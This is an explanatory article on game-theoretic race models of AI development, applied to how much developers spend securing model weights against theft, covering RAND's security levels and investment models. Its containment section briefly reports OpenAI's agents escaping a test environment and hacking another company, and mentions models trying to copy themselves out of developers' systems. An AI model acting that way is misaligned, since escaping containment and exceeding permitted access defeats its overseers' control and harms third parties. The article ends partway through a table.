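# Race models and how much AI developers spend on security

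## What is a race model, and what does security mean in one?

A race model is a simple mathematical game in which several players compete to finish something first, and each can go faster by taking less care. Researchers have applied such models to artificial intelligence (AI) since 2013. The players are developers, meaning organisations that build AI models at or near the frontier. Security is one kind of care they can cut back on. It means preventing outsiders, especially foreign states, from copying a trained model.

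Suppose two developers, A and B, are equally close to finishing a model that will dominate its market. Each has to decide whether to pause development for six months to secure its systems against theft. A would like to, because a model that a thief can also run or sell is worth much less to A. But if B keeps going, it will finish first, and A will have a well-secured model that is only second best. If B pauses too, A loses no ground. So A has to guess what B will do before it can decide, and B has to guess what A will do.

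Economists call a situation a game when several players make choices and each player's payoff, meaning what it gets, depends on everyone's choices. The prize is how much more the winner gets than a loser. A contest function converts the players' speeds into each one's chance of winning. The faster developer almost always wins under a steep contest function, while luck matters a lot under a flat one.

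Some invented numbers make the example concrete. Let the prize be 100. If A and B make the same choice, each wins with probability one half. If only one of them hardens, its chance drops to one in five. A winner that hardened keeps the whole prize. A winner that skipped the work faces an even chance of theft, and a theft costs it 80 of its 100, so its victory is worth 60 on average. Multiplying each chance of winning by the value of the win gives the payoffs:

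| | B hardens | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A hardens** | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 48 |
| **A skips** | A 48, B 20 | A 30, B 30 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. This game has two, one where both developers harden and one where both skip hardening. If both harden, A's payoff would fall from 50 to 48 if it skipped. If both skip, A's payoff would fall from 30 to 20 if it hardened alone. Both developers prefer the secure outcome, but if both are skipping, they can reach it only if both change.

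If a theft reduces the winner's payoff by 40 instead of 80, an insecure win is worth 80. Skipping then yields 64 against a rival that hardens, compared with 50 for hardening. Against a rival that skips, it yields 40, compared with 20 for hardening. The only remaining equilibrium is the one in which both developers skip and get 40 each, although both would get 50 if they both hardened.

The table also omits harm to people other than the developers. If a criminal gang uses the stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital's loss appears in neither developer's payoff. This loss is an externality, a harm that a choice imposes on someone other than the person or company making it. A developer that skips security also hurts its rival by reducing the rival's chance of winning. The two effects should be treated separately, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a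 similar split between a "contest part" of racing and a "hazard externality".

### What there is to steal, and who would want it

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. For a frontier model they fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, studies them because they sum up everything expensive about a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Anyone who wants to reproduce the weights without stealing them needs the chips, the data and the methods, but a thief needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half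 a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

Theft also ends any control the developer had over the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that a thief can remove a model's safeguards and doesn't face the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain its developer.

Besides its model weights, a developer has secrets in the techniques and design know-how behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers these secrets. A person can pass on some of them in a short conversation, which makes them harder to guard than a weights file of several terabytes, and good weight security may do little to protect them.

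The possible thieves differ enormously in means. At the small end, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers at Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude models to get into the ChatGPT accounts of some users of OpenAI's community forum, including OpenAI employees, in under three days. One of them thought it would have taken him two to three months alone. The researchers wanted a bug bounty, and getting into these accounts is very different from getting into a server that stores model weights, so the episode is better evidence that skilled hacking is getting easier than of how safe weights are.

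Competitors have a motive too, and they may not need to steal the weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies accuse six China-based AI firms of distilling American models on a large scale. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. RAND counts it among its 38 ways of attacking weights, because a developer can lose part of the weights' value even if nobody steals them.

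States are the hardest case. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues that China would gain most from models that American developers use internally and have not released. China could use them for cyber operations, to speed up its own AI research, or to get around export controls on chips by distilling them into cheaper models. The piece discusses China's motive but documents no attempt to steal a model's weights.

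Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two. The lack of confirmed thefts is less reassuring than it sounds, because RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to also said that the public never hears of the vast majority of top-end state attacks they know about.

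### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades security by the strongest attacker that a system can probably withstand. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every door at random | Multifactor login, access logs, the protections of an ordinary cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
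| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

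RAND is less confident that systems at the top of the scale would stop their attackers. It says that an SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but says only that someone could plausibly claim an SL5 system thwarts most of its attackers. In 2024 RAND thought that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

A non-profit task force has since tried to work out what SL5 would require. The draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion. To defend against this, it prescribes a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", each confined to a single building, with a physical cap on how much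 data can leave. Nobody may enter the protected rooms alone. The task force's goal is that by 2028 or 2029, developers could implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. They would have to start preparing years ahead, because shielded buildings and suitable chips take so long to make.

A race model reduces all of this to one number, the probability that nobody steals the winner's weights. For a given RAND level, that number depends on who is trying to steal them. At SL3, it might be close to 1 if only criminals are interested, and much lower once a major state makes the theft a priority.

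In a race model, a developer's opponent is a rival developer, and theft is usually a background risk rather than the choice of a thief who is also a player. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) instead models a defender and an attacker who each choose how much to invest in AI and respond to each other's choices.

### How security slows a developer down

The six months in the example stand for several kinds of lost time, including time lost by restricting who may work with the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how strict to be. Some insisted that a developer must cut the number of authorised people to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thinks that restricted interfaces, which let researchers use the weights without being able to copy them, can considerably ease the conflict between security and access.

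Isolated networks slow work down every day. Under the SL5 draft, researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because every program has to be tested and signed first. Large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. And if a system on the isolated network breaks, RAND's version of SL5 forbids plugging in an outside device to find out why, even when the repair is urgent.

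Vetting slows hiring and limits what people can do once they arrive. The SL5 draft sorts staff into five tiers and requires everyone below the highest tier to have an escort in the protected rooms. Security also requires engineers to build the restricted interfaces, audit the hardware and keep trying to break into the company's own systems. A developer that gives this work to its best programmers takes them off the next model. A developer may also have to hold back a finished model until its defences are ready, which is the most visible delay in a race.

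Some precautions require little sacrifice. An organisation gets much of SL1 simply by using modern platforms. RAND finds that cost and effort rise significantly from level to level, and that SL4 requires much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Race models represent the whole burden by an empirical quantity, the speed cost of security, which is the share of its speed that a developer gives up for full security.

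### Security, safety and containment

Security is different from safety. An AI model is safe if it behaves as its developer intends, and secure if outsiders can't take it. A thief can steal a safe model and remove its safeguards, and a developer can keep a dangerous model secure.

Containment means keeping a developer's agents (models that carry out actions on their own) inside the environment where the developer is testing them. It differs from preventing theft because the threat starts inside that environment rather than outside. Containment failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company's systems broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*.

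In practice the defences overlap. Cutting a network off from outside connections, for example, hinders both spies and an AI agent trying to escape. Thiergart and colleagues class a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems as a distinct form of insider threat, and say that the protections against it have much in common with those against states. However, their draft contains no measures aimed specifically at such models. A developer could therefore score well on preventing theft and badly on containment, and the security level in a race model covers only theft.

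### Where race models come from

The mathematics of race models dates from around 1980, when economists began to model firms that spend money on research to reach a patentable invention first. According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the earliest of these patent-race models had each firm decide once how much to invest, and economists used them to study how market structure affects the intensity and speed of research. Models from the 1980s, including one that Drew Fudenberg co-wrote in 1983, let firms watch and respond to one another, so a firm could leapfrog its rival or give up. Hurrying in a patent race may waste money, but it doesn't endanger anyone.

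AI race models added the risk of disaster. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013), teams get ahead by skimping on safety precautions, but this makes disaster more likely if they win. Later models kept this trade-off and changed its details. In *To regulate or not* (2019), acting safely costs a participant money and also slows it down. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose "safe" or "unsafe" in every round before either learns the other's choice, and an unlucky company loses all its earnings, including the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

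These are all models of safety, as is nearly everything else in the literature. In them, the disaster comes from the technology itself, and the careless act is building it too fast. A theft, by contrast, requires a thief, leaves the developer's own model working as well as before, and may give a copy to a competitor or a hostile government. Anyone using a race model to predict how much developers will spend on security therefore has to argue that security shares the features of safety that the result depends on, which are that it slows development and that a developer that neglects it escapes part of the damage.

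## How does the basic race model set the level of precaution?

In the example with developers A and B, each could only harden or skip the work. Armstrong and colleagues let any number of developers each choose a level of precaution, from none to full, and work out which levels they settle on. They published the model in 2013 as a report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and in 2016 in the journal *AI and Society*.

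### The rules

In the model, n developers compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is how fast its talent, money and other resources would let it go without precautions. Capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each developer then chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (full). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.

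The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI gets built. A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, which means a developer regards a rival's safe win as 40% as bad as a disaster. At e = 1, the developer regards the two as equally bad. The model leaves out developers that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

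Full precaution always lowers a developer's score by one point, so μ measures how widely developers differ in capability relative to that penalty. If μ is 10, the capability gap between two developers is usually too big for the weaker one to close by taking fewer precautions. If μ is 0.1, capability hardly matters and the less careful developer nearly always wins.

### When nobody knows any capability

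In the first case, developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

All the developers are then in the same position, so they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, imagine that one developer trims its precaution by a tiny amount ε:

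- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so taking the win from a rival is worth es. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ.
- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε × 1/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal. Setting se/μ = 1/n gives

s = μ/(en),

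or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The gain from cutting is proportional to s, because a win is worth more when everyone is careful. As precaution falls, the win becomes less worth taking, and this is why the race stops before precaution reaches zero.

With five developers, μ = 2 and e = 1, the formula gives s = 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 60%. Each developer's expected payoff is one fifth of 0.4, or 0.08. If all five took full precaution, each would expect 0.20, but any one of them could then gain by reducing its precaution a little.

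### When each developer knows only its own capability

Now let each developer know its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Its precaution can depend on x, so the equilibrium is a rule s(x) rather than a single number. Armstrong and colleagues assume that more capable developers still end up with higher scores. A developer then wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which happens with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

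If it trims its precaution by ε, it overtakes rivals slightly more capable than itself. Those rivals spend part of their extra capability on precaution, at a rate s′(x), so scores rise more slowly than capability and the extra ε of score overtakes rivals who are up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) more capable. The chance of winning therefore rises by

ε × (n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / [(1 − s′(x))μⁿ⁻¹].

Each extra win is again worth es. The loss is ε times the chance that it would have won anyway, (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting gain equal to loss and cancelling leaves

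e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)).

A straight line through zero solves this equation, namely

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. At e = 1 this becomes x/n, and the problem is the same as bidding in a sealed-bid auction. The developer's score is its bid, and its precaution is what it has left if it wins. With more bidders, each has to bid closer to its limit.

### When everyone knows every capability

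If all capabilities are public, only the top two developers matter. Let Δ be the lead of the first over the second, and let the leader choose precaution s. To beat it, the runner-up has to cut its own precaution to just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It stays out as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore takes as much precaution as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake it, which is s = Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is larger than e. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also gives the runner-up's choice, (1 − e)Δ/e. At e = 1 this is zero, so the runner-up takes no precautions and is just behind the leader, and it would win if the leader took any more precaution. If two developers are level, neither takes any precaution.

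The table gives the average risk of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What developers know | Winner's precaution (at most 1) | Risk with two developers | Risk with five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(en) | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 0.42 | 0.67 |

With two developers whose capabilities are random between 0 and 2, the higher capability averages 4/3. In the private case, the winner's precaution is half its capability, so it averages 2/3. In the public case, the winner's lead also averages 2/3, but any lead beyond 1 adds no further precaution, so average precaution is only 0.58. With five developers, the private and public risks are almost the same (0.667 and 0.672).

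### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

In the table, risk never falls as developers learn more. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that true knowledge does harm.

Learning their own capability does harm because it leads weak developers to cut their precautions. A developer that knows it is weak also knows it is unlikely to win, so it gives up little by cutting them. Slightly stronger developers then have to cut theirs to stay ahead, and the same pressure passes to each stronger developer in turn. A developer that doesn't know whether it is weak or strong has more to lose by cutting its precautions.

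The effect of moving from private to public knowledge is less clear-cut. With private knowledge, a winner takes big risks only if its capability is low, and it can win with low capability only if every other developer's capability is low too. When μ is large and there are n developers, the chance of this shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ. With public knowledge, a winner takes big risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, and the chance of this shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ. Doubling a large μ roughly halves the risk in the public case, but with five developers it divides the risk in the private case by 32.

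When μ and e are both low, however, public information is safer than private. For two developers with μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 0.50 with no information, 0.78 with private information and 0.67 with public information. If μ rises to 2, the risks are 0, 0.19 and 0.23, so private information is safer than public, as is usual. The order switches at a μ of about 1.67. More generally, the formulas make public information safer than private whenever μ is below e and e is below 1.

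The exception arises because a developer might have almost no capability. In the private case, such a developer drops almost all precaution, and every other developer has to score above it, so no developer's precaution can exceed its own capability. If μ is small, this limit keeps precaution low even among developers that barely mind losing. In the public case, a runner-up that barely minds losing stays out of the race, and the leader can predict this.

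The abstract of the 2013 report says that danger increases the more developers know, and doesn't mention the exception. The abstract of the 2016 version adds a different caveat, "Should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis". Several later models make it possible to check whether they do.

### If luck matters, or developers can react

In the original model, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this rule with a contest function in which a number m, the decisiveness of the race, controls how much a small advantage improves the chance of winning. At m = 0, all competitors are equally likely to win, and as m grows without limit, the results approach those of the original model.

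Even a moderate amount of luck greatly changes the public case. In the original model, two equally capable developers choose no precaution. Under the new contest function, trimming precaution by ε raises a developer's chance of winning by εm/4. As before, an extra win is worth es and the loss is ε/2, so the gain and loss balance at s = 2/(em). With e = 1, precaution is 0.2 at m = 10 and full at m = 2. The original result of zero precaution therefore depends on developers being certain that a tiny advantage will decide the race.

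The information result depends on the same certainty. In an example with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. Ignorance of all capabilities is at least as safe as private knowledge at every level of decisiveness, so this part of the original claim holds up better.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take. It spent heavily and went ahead with the first test despite Edward Teller's fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the theory, but it doesn't isolate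 the effect of decisiveness, because the United States had also entered the war by then. Physicists on the project also did the calculations Teller wanted and found that igniting the atmosphere was improbable.

The original model also has only one round, so no developer can slow down and wait to see whether a rival follows. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each developer cuts precautions a little, sees the others do the same and cuts again, but they model only the end result.

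In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and there is a risk of disaster only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves to match safety. Suppose racing together makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and safety improves at half the firms' top speed. Pacing then reduces growth by 5 percentage points, and both firms are better off pacing if racing carries a risk equivalent to more than 5% a year.

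In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether firms race or pace depends on the level of risk. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing isn't. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, and at high risk racing no longer is. Pacing can last because a firm that falls behind races to catch up, so pulling ahead brings only a temporary advantage. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because it delays the rival's response, whereas in the 2013 model ignorance of rivals often makes developers safer.

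*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives figures for another race with many rounds. Two players who always act safely earn 59 each. A player who always acts unsafely against a safe rival earns 121.6 unless a disaster wipes out its earnings, while the rival earns 5.4. If both always act unsafely, each earns 68 unless a disaster strikes it. Both acting safely is an equilibrium if the chance of disaster is at least 0.515, because a player who switched to acting unsafely would then expect to earn no more than 59. Both acting unsafely is an equilibrium if that chance is at most 0.921. Between these two probabilities, the outcome depends on what the players expect of each other, as it did for A and B. The 2013 model gives only one outcome for each set of numbers, so trust between the players cannot change it.

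### If developers differ, or precaution gets more expensive

The developers in the original model differ only in capability, which is drawn from the same range for each. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, instead starts with two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of experts.

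Four outcomes are possible. Both states may pause or both may race, much as in the original model. The other two are new. In the first, both states would prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. In the second, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races because racing is its only chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues attribute the new outcomes partly to letting a catastrophe be worse than victory is good. That change is smaller than it looks, because the 2013 model depends only on the relative gaps between the three payoffs. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. Rescaling these payoffs to run from 0 to 1 gives an enmity of e = W/(1 + C). If the loser gets nothing and a catastrophe is four times as bad as victory is good, then W = 1, C = 4 and e = 0.2.

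Limiting the developers to two options matters more. Two equally capable developers that know they are equal both end up at zero if they can choose any s. If they can choose only 1 or 0.85 and both choose 1, each expects a payoff of 1 − e/2. A developer that switches to 0.85 wins for certain and expects 0.85, so full precaution is stable if e is at most 0.3. It is also stable for both to choose 0.85. The race to zero happens through many small cuts, each just enough to get ahead, so it can't happen if small cuts aren't available. Real developers have more than two options, but they can't adjust their precautions by a hundredth of a percent.

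The assumption that precaution and capability trade one for one is partly a choice of units. As Bova and colleagues explain, μ already measures capability against the difficulty of full safety, so μ rises if precaution becomes easier. The real restriction is that the last unit of precaution reduces capability no more than the first, whereas the cost of security rises significantly from one RAND level to the next.

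Suppose instead that a developer loses s² points for precaution level s, so that full precaution still loses one point but the early steps lose very little. In the case without information, developers then balance gain and loss where 2s² = μ/(en). With μ = 2 and e = 1, five developers now choose 0.45 instead of 0.40, and two choose 0.71 instead of 1. Because each further step loses more points than the one before, developers keep the early precautions in an intense race but drop the last ones even in a mild race.

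The original model also leaves out the risks that losers create. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a case in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, for instance because both sides run dangerous tests. In a race where the higher score always wins, two developers with μ = 2, e = 1 and no information halve their precaution from 1 to 0.5 if winner and loser contribute equally to the risk. Each now gets only part of the benefit of its own care. Precaution against theft could fall in a similar way if the second-best AI model is also worth stealing.

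Finally, a disaster in the model leaves everyone with nothing. This could mean extinction, but Bova and colleagues point out that a disaster leading to a complete ban on the technology would have the same effect, because the winner would still lose its whole gain. If the winner kept half its gain after a disaster, it would have only half as much to lose and would cut precaution further.

### Reading the model as one of security

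To apply the model to security, let s be the probability that nobody steals the winner's weights. Capability can be measured in months. Suppose full security delays a developer by six months, and differences in capability alone would spread the developers' finishing dates evenly over a year. Then μ is 12 divided by 6, or 2, as in the table. The lead Δ is also measured in units of the six-month delay, so a developer three months ahead of the runner-up has Δ = 0.5. If capabilities are public and e is 1, that developer chooses a security level of 0.5. A technique that cut the delay to three months would double both μ and Δ without making anyone more capable.

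Security may affect which of the three information cases applies. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the public case also describes a world in which espionage makes it impossible to keep secrets. A developer that keeps spies out may therefore change what its rivals know about it.

Enmity is harder to translate. It would measure how bad a rival's secure win is for a developer, compared with winning and then having its weights stolen. A developer may keep much of its prize after a theft, so losing the race could easily be worse for it. That would put e above 1, outside the range that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

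## How does security differ from safety in a race?

In the 2013 model, a winner that causes a disaster ends up with nothing. If a thief copies the winner's weights, the winner still has a working model, customers, engineers and data centres. It loses only the part of the prize that came from being the model's sole owner. A safety disaster would hurt the developer as well as other people, so the developer would have a strong reason of its own to prevent one. After a theft, the developer may be doing quite well while other people bear most of the damage.

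A racing developer still has a selfish reason to buy some security, because theft can take away the lead it raced for. Suppose the prize is worth 100, of which 60 comes from having a model that nobody else can offer and 40 from the developer's customers and computing capacity. If a theft immediately ends that exclusivity, the winner loses 60, so λ, its private loss from theft as a share of the prize, is 0.6. If the thief needs six months to put the model to use, and the developer has a better one by then, λ is much lower.

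This also answers the question about enmity left open above. A secure win is worth 100, a win followed by theft 40, and a lost race 0. Compared with a secure win, losing the race is 100 worse and being robbed is 60 worse, so enmity, e, equals 100/60, or 1/λ. It exceeds 1 whenever a robbed winner keeps anything. The formulas from the 2013 model don't carry over directly, because a disaster in that model also takes away whatever the losers had.

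### Who bears the loss

If the thief is a criminal gang, most of the victims are probably outsiders. A gang that uses a stolen model to break into other companies has little effect on the developer's sales. Surnow's *Who Pays?* gives some idea of what such attacks cost. Colonial Pipeline paid hackers $4.4 million in 2021, the casino company Caesars paid $15 million in 2023, and a law firm paid $19 million in 2026. The victims also faced interrupted business, legal fees and repairs. None of these attacks involved stolen model weights, but they show who pays when criminals become better at hacking. The developer would lose more if the gang blackmailed it or published the weights.

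A competitor is the thief most likely to hurt the developer itself. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way of hiding weights in a chip's memory, argues that a competitor could offer a stolen model at negligible marginal cost and wipe out the original developer's advantage. That would put λ close to 1, but the argument is slightly overstated, because the competitor still has to pay for computing power and find customers. If it sells the model openly, it also risks getting caught. Banerjee suggests in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into a suspicious rival product. A competitor that studies the stolen model privately runs less risk, but it also takes fewer customers from the developer.

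Theft by a rival state may do little harm to the developer but great harm to its home country. Banerjee argues, in a post he says he wrote hastily, that a state such as Russia couldn't undercut OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. The state could instead use the model for surveillance or weapons development, or sell it to another government, perhaps for over $100 million. An unreleased model that speeds up AI research would be worth even more, because a country that was behind could use it to catch up. The developer might then lose its lead, so λ for theft by a state depends on what the state does with the model and whether the state's companies compete with the developer.

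Other developers in the victim's country would lose ground too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a theft could erase years of a country's technological advantage. Situational Awareness' essay *lock down the labs* compares such a theft to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. Only a small part of these national losses would reduce the developer's own profits.

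The difference between thieves matters because a developer can choose which to defend against. If competitors threaten a developer's profits most, it has a good commercial reason to reach RAND's SL3, which covers industrial spies, and a weaker one to reach the higher levels meant for states. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, similarly said in a February 2024 talk that companies' incentives might be enough to get them to SL3, or SL4 for some, but not to SL5.

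A hacked developer may not suffer the private loss it fears. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, points out that if the public never learns of a hack, it could harm users and national security without causing the company any direct financial or reputational loss. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) notes that such externalities can make it rational for companies to spend less on security than is best for society.

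### What would a single company spend?

Even a company with no rivals wouldn't buy all the security it could. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a piece of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. They made the following assumptions:

- The company cares only about average gains and losses, so it treats a 10% chance of losing $1 million like a certain loss of $100,000.
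- It makes one decision about one threat, and it can't change how likely an attack is.
- Security costs only money, with no fixed cost at the start, so even the first dollar reduces the risk.
- Each further dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and no amount reduces it to zero.

Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more, and let L be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance of an attack. The expected loss is then vL. Spending z dollars lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), so the net benefit is

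[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. The best amount depends on the shape of S. Gordon and Loeb tried two broad families of functions for S, and in both the best amount never exceeded about 37% of the expected loss.

Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* mentions a simpler function that has the same limit and shows where the 37% comes from. Suppose every additional dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. Let x be the number of dollars by which the first dollar reduces the expected loss. The best spending, as a share of the expected loss, is then ln(x)/x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x is 1, the first dollar only breaks even and the company spends nothing. If x is 100, security is so effective that the company spends only about 5% of the expected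 loss. The share is highest when x is 2.718, at 1/2.718, or 36.8%. The company then spends 37% of its expected loss and removes 63% of that loss.

The limit is a maximum, and the best amount to spend is often lower. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, a company faces an expected loss of $400,000, and spending $100,000 on security would halve it. The company should spend exactly that, or 25% of the expected loss, because another $100,000 would reduce the loss by only about $67,000 more.

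Some risks aren't worth reducing. In one of their two families, protecting very vulnerable information is so expensive that a company with $400,000 at stake should invest only if v is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it a reasonable budget makes too little difference. A developer could reason the same way about a top-priority attack by a major state if it thinks anything short of SL5 would barely lower the chance of theft.

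The 37% limit doesn't always hold. Willemson found functions that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions but justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition on the smoothness of the curve allows the figure to come arbitrarily close to 100%. In those cases each dollar reduces the risk by almost as much as the one before, so if full protection costs slightly less than the expected loss, the company should buy nearly all of it.

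The amount worth spending on security can also rise when the thief responds to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also decides how much to invest. In that model, a defender may find it worthwhile to spend as much as the whole potential loss, and Gordon and Loeb's figures are generally too low. This matters for AI because a state can put more effort into an attack if its first attempts fail.

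A more basic limitation is that Gordon and Loeb count only "the monetary loss to the firm". They say the model isn't meant for national or public assets, or for losses that could be catastrophic. Suppose a theft has a 50% chance of happening and would cost a developer $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion. The developer's expected loss is $500 million, so the model's limit on its security spending is 37% of that, or $184 million, however large or small the harm to others. Counting everyone's losses would raise the expected loss to $5.5 billion and the limit to about $2 billion.

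Ladish's very rough guess was that reaching SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's total budget. Under the 37% limit, spending that much would make commercial sense only if the company expected its own losses from theft to equal at least nine-tenths of its budget over the same period.

Outsiders' losses can influence a company's choice if the outsiders are its customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models everyday AI errors, such as bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot, with a function of the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's. The agencies pay the model's provider more for access to a safer model, but the provider gets only part of the benefit of its work on safety and may therefore invest too little. A hospital that criminals attack with a stolen model may never have dealt with the developer, so it has no such way to pay for better security.

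### A small model of a security race

Gordon and Loeb left out any advantage from moving first, which is the main subject of a race model. Brundage thinks security burdens AI companies more by slowing them down than through its direct costs. The illustrative model below uses invented numbers and combines lost speed with a partial private loss.

There are n equally capable developers, and each chooses a security level s between 0 and 1. A developer's speed is 1 − ks, where k is the speed cost of security, so at k = 0.8 full security takes away 80% of its speed. Its chance of winning is its share of all the developers' speed added together. This is a fairly flat contest function. The prize is 1 and losers get nothing. If a thief copies the winner's weights, which happens with probability 1 − s, the winner loses the share λ of the prize. A developer's expected payoff is therefore

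(own speed ÷ total speed) × (1 − λ + λs).

To find the equilibrium, suppose that all developers choose the same s and one of them raises its security by a tiny amount ε:

- A win becomes more valuable, because theft is less likely. Its value rises by the fraction ελ/(1 − λ + λs).
- The developer's speed falls by the fraction εk/(1 − ks). Its own speed makes up 1/n of the total, so the total falls a little too, and its chance of winning falls only by M times that fraction, where M = 1 − 1/n.

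In equilibrium the two effects cancel out:

λ/(1 − λ + λs) = kM/(1 − ks).

Multiplying out gives λ − λks = kM(1 − λ) + kMλs. Collecting the terms with s on one side gives

s* = [λ − kM(1 − λ)] / [λk(1 + M)],

or 0 if the formula gives less than 0, and 1 if it gives more than 1. The logarithm of a developer's payoff is a concave function of its own s, meaning that it has a single peak, so no larger change in security would do better either.

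With two developers, M is 0.5. If k = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, the top of the fraction is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the bottom is 0.6, so both developers choose 0.5. The next table shows their choices for other values of λ.

| Private loss λ | Security level s* | Chance that the winner is robbed | Each developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
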